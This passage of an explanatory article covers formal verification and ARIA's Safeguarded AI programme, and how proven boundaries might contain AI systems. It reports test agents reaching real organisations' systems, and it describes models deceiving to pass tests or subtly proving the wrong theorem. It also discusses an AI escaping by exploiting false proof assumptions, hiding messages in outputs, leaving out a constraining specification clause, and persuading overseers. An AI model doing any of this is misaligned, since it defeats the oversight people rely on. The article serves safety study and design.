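seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took 11 more, and the team spent another nine improving its tools. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues put the limit for such proofs at programs of around 100,000 lines and doubted that people would ever fully verify all software. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 27 times as long as seL4's and took 11 days, so writing proofs should be a much smaller obstacle now, although a line of mathematics and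 a line of program proof aren't equivalent.

Writing the specification may remain slow. CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C programs into machine code, took only three person-years. The translated program must behave like the original, and Fisher and colleagues think the work was quick partly because this goal is easy to state. Nobody can say so briefly what a microkernel should do.

The researchers also assumed that attackers could not touch the vehicle or jam its radio, and that the hardware worked correctly. seL4's secrecy proofs don't cover timing channels, through which one program learns about another by measuring how long operations take. The argument that the whole vehicle was secure was partly informal, though *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a complete proof as feasible.

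Errors do turn up in what the proofs leave out. In 2011 the programming researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that he had found in C compilers by testing them on randomly generated programs. Some were in the partly verified compiler CompCert, either in a part that its author had not verified or in its model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, Regehr had found no bugs in CompCert's verified part of the kind he had found in the same part of every other compiler he tested. An AI system trying to escape its limits would likewise do best to look for false assumptions in the proofs.

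### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Britain's ARIA hoped to extend guarantees like these to powerful AI. Dalrymple started its Safeguarded AI programme, which had a budget of £59 million according to the introduction to the podcast. In the thesis he published in early 2024, he planned for the programme to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This success would help build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

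The programme planned to spend £18 million on training AI systems to use its tools, but it cancelled that work shortly before applications closed, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so he thought AI systems would soon gain many of the intended abilities without the funding. He told colleagues that he would probably select no teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and they agreed to cancel the work.

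The money went to the tools themselves, and Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as their first showpiece. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send messages over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's incoming chief executive at the time, had led HACMS.

By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and had replaced the original thesis with one that aims to make society more resilient. The new thesis begins with cybersecurity and leaves energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems until the tools mature.

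ARIA's stated reasons for these changes have little to do with whether proofs work, so this history is weak evidence that the original idea failed. ARIA cancelled the training because AI was improving faster than expected, which if anything supports the prediction that AI would become good at proving. It gave up on consensus for political reasons, and it chose cybersecurity because the need was urgent and results come quickly there.

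The history doesn't show that the original idea would have worked either. People already know how to write useful specifications in cybersecurity, and HACMS had shown in principle that the approach worked there. The harder question was whether people could model the physical world well enough to prove an AI system safe in it. When Dalrymple gave the interview, that part of the programme was still all theory, and the first useful tools were due at the end of 2027.

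### Why Dalrymple changed his mind

Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and became a technical adviser. ARIA (2026) reported the change in an article about its directors' fixed terms. In the interview, Dalrymple explains how his thinking has changed.

Part of the explanation is that he now thinks the plan would take too long, because the method would have to be ready already to keep a dangerous superintelligence from being deployed. In 2022 he predicted that the plan would take five to ten years, while another researcher thought it would take 30 to 60.

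Another part is politics, because the plan needed everyone with enough computing power to adopt safe methods. In late 2025, Reuters reported that China had a huge project to build the advanced chip-making machines that it can't buy from the Dutch company ASML. Dalrymple thinks this report ended any chance of a deal to slow down, whether or not the project succeeds, because each side now has reason to believe it could win a race. He still thinks the two countries could agree to keep the public from using the most dangerous abilities of advanced models.

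He remains confident that the approach is technically feasible within limits. If people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard, he thinks they could build a container that would hold a superintelligence for at least 20 or 30 years, which he calls "the easy part". He also still believes in world models, because the best scientific theories are short even when the designs based on them are very complicated. He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing a shared model with AI's help. An AI system might use that model to prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, though nobody could use it to forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

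The biggest change concerns values. He has tested new models since GPT-2 by talking to them, and since 2025 most have struck him as increasingly wise. In 2022 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe at over 70%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In the interview he puts doom below 5%.

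He was trying to build a system in which nobody would have to judge an AI's values, but he now relies on his own judgement of them. He says he can't pass his evidence on to others, and that they shouldn't change their minds just because he is convinced. In the same Transformer article, Leike says alignment research is still on "easy mode" because models aren't yet truly superhuman.

Dalrymple has also become warier of using checks in training. In 2025 he recommended proof checkers to AI companies as a source of feedback, because a checker that covers every case is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. He now advises against rewarding models for passing tests, since some ways of passing involve deception. He thinks rewarding valid Lean proofs may still be acceptable, but expects more capable systems to find ways around that too, such as subtly proving the wrong theorem.

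In his new plan, well-intentioned AI systems would use proofs to cooperate against rogue ones, for example by jointly building verified operating systems. An agent can prove to its partners that its code is free of certain flaws, but it has no way to prove that it means well. Dalrymple's answer is to spread decisions over many agents. If 20 agents each had a one in 1,000 chance of turning on the group on any given day, and their failures were independent, 11 of them would practically never do so on the same day. But if a shared flaw made them all turn together on one day in 1,000, the chance of this happening within a year would be

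1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%.

He therefore wants the agents to have different instructions and preferably to run on different models. People again have to judge how independent the agents' failures would be.

### Harms that a boundary can stop

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached the computer systems of real organisations. A proven boundary ought to prevent this, and the rule the agents broke is easy to specify. If *A* is the list of addresses that belong to the test, then for every connection *c* that the agents open,

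destination(*c*) ∈ *A*.

The rule needs no definition of harm and no model of society. Enforcing it is harder, because the software that runs such tests is much larger than seL4 and somebody has to configure it correctly. HACMS had the same difficulty, since a vehicle's computer could have tens of thousands of separate objects and permissions. The researchers wrote a short description of which components could communicate, and a tool generated the detailed settings and a proof that they matched the description. AI companies could try something similar, so that reviewers could check a short description instead of thousands of settings.

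The proof would still hold if the list were bad. If somebody added a real company's address to *A* by mistake, the agents could attack that company without breaking the rule. If the list included a public site from which the agents needed to download software, and that site also accepted uploads, an agent could post a harmful program there for strangers to install.

A proven limit can also be a physical boundary. Late in HACMS, researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides the other software if a vehicle tries to leave a defined area. Dalrymple suggests verifying that a factory run by a superintelligence makes only protective masks, which is far easier than verifying that a genetic sequence is harmless.

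| Possible harm | A boundary that people could specify | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test attack a real company | Connections only to listed addresses | Harm through a listed address |
| A drone flies somewhere dangerous | The drone stays inside a mapped area | Harm inside the area |
| A factory makes weapons | The robots make only masks | Masks that don't work |
| An agent hides a flaw in a program | The program has none of the listed flaws | Flaws that nobody listed |
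| An adviser misleads a minister | A limit on the length and number of messages | What the messages persuade the minister to do |

### Harm through permitted channels

seL4 did not stop the Little Bird's camera compartment from communicating with the rest of the aircraft, because the camera's job was to help with navigation. The worst an attacker could do from there was send false data to the software that managed the mission. That software checked the data, which worked in the test, but a program can reject an impossible reading more easily than a plausible false one.

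An AI adviser is in the same position as the camera, because people want its messages to influence what they do. The health ministry could run its adviser in a perfect container that let out only text on the minister's screen. A message that persuaded the minister to choose the wrong programme would not breach the container's limits. This gap is serious, given how well AI persuaded people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

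Dalrymple accepts that people can't safely talk to a hostile superintelligence in a box. He would give it only problems with a single correct answer because, as Ammann also argues, these leave it no room to hide messages. Most design problems have many good answers, so people would have to add tie-breakers. For a mask, they might specify the cost, weight and efficiency, then ask for the smoothest shape, then the most even curvature, and so on for perhaps 50 criteria that they may not care about. If 1,024 designs met the main requirements and each tie-breaker ruled out half of those left, ten tie-breakers would leave a single design.

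The design can still fail if the criteria are incomplete. If they don't require that people can breathe easily through the mask, the only design that meets them might be one that nobody can wear.

Dalrymple estimates that tasks with unique answers produce 5–12% of GDP. If this rough figure is right, at least 88% of the economy would be left to systems whose outputs allow some choice. A company that restricted its AI systems to tasks with unique answers would give up most of what its competitors sell, so the restriction would probably last only if everyone had to follow it. Dalrymple no longer expects that kind of agreement.

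Some harm might involve no misbehaviour. Dalrymple thinks people will gradually and voluntarily hand over their decisions to AI systems until, within about a century, biological humans have no power left. He considers this inevitable and not necessarily bad. Many people would disagree with the second claim, but a boundary on what AI systems can do would not prevent the handover, because people would have authorised each step. Ammann treats this as an open problem for institutions, which need to govern the technology without people losing the means to keep those institutions working in their interests.

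### Who writes the specification

Ammann explains in her thesis that as AI takes over proving, the only things people still have to trust are the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Her programme is therefore funding tools to help people write and audit both. The tools would help people state vague goals precisely, look for hidden assumptions, and see odd cases that a specification allows.

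AI agents would do much of the drafting, so their values would still matter. If an agent drafted a specification of 300 sensible clauses but left out the one that would have stopped it, reviewers would find nothing wrong with any clause they read. Ammann doesn't want anyone to trust the agents blindly, but she acknowledges that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She leaves open whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Having several unrelated models look for missing clauses would reduce the risk, though they may all overlook the same one.

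Even honest drafters would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom. Ammann wants the people affected to deliberate about this and is interested in mathematical bargaining rules for combining their preferences when they disagree.

Suppose a city is deciding what share *x* of its area delivery drones may fly over, and a proven geofence will keep them inside it. The company gains 10*x*. The residents gain 6*x*(1 − *x*), because they like the deliveries but the noise has cancelled the benefit by the time drones fly everywhere. A well-known rule from the mathematician John Nash maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal:

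10*x* × 6*x*(1 − *x*) = 60*x*²(1 − *x*).

| Rule | Share of the city open to drones |
|---|---|
| Do what is best for the residents | 50% |
| Maximise the product of the gains (Nash) | 67% |
| Maximise the sum of the gains | 100% |

Maximising the sum requires somebody to choose a common unit for the company's profits and the residents' comfort. Nash's rule gives the same answer whatever the units, but that answer depends on what would happen without a deal. The 67% share applies if no drones would fly without one. If they already flew everywhere, any restriction would cost the company money, so it would refuse to bargain and the share would stay at 100%.

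The city could prove that the drones stay inside any of these areas. It would first have to choose a rule and a starting point, and decide whether people who live just outside the city but hear the drones should have a say.
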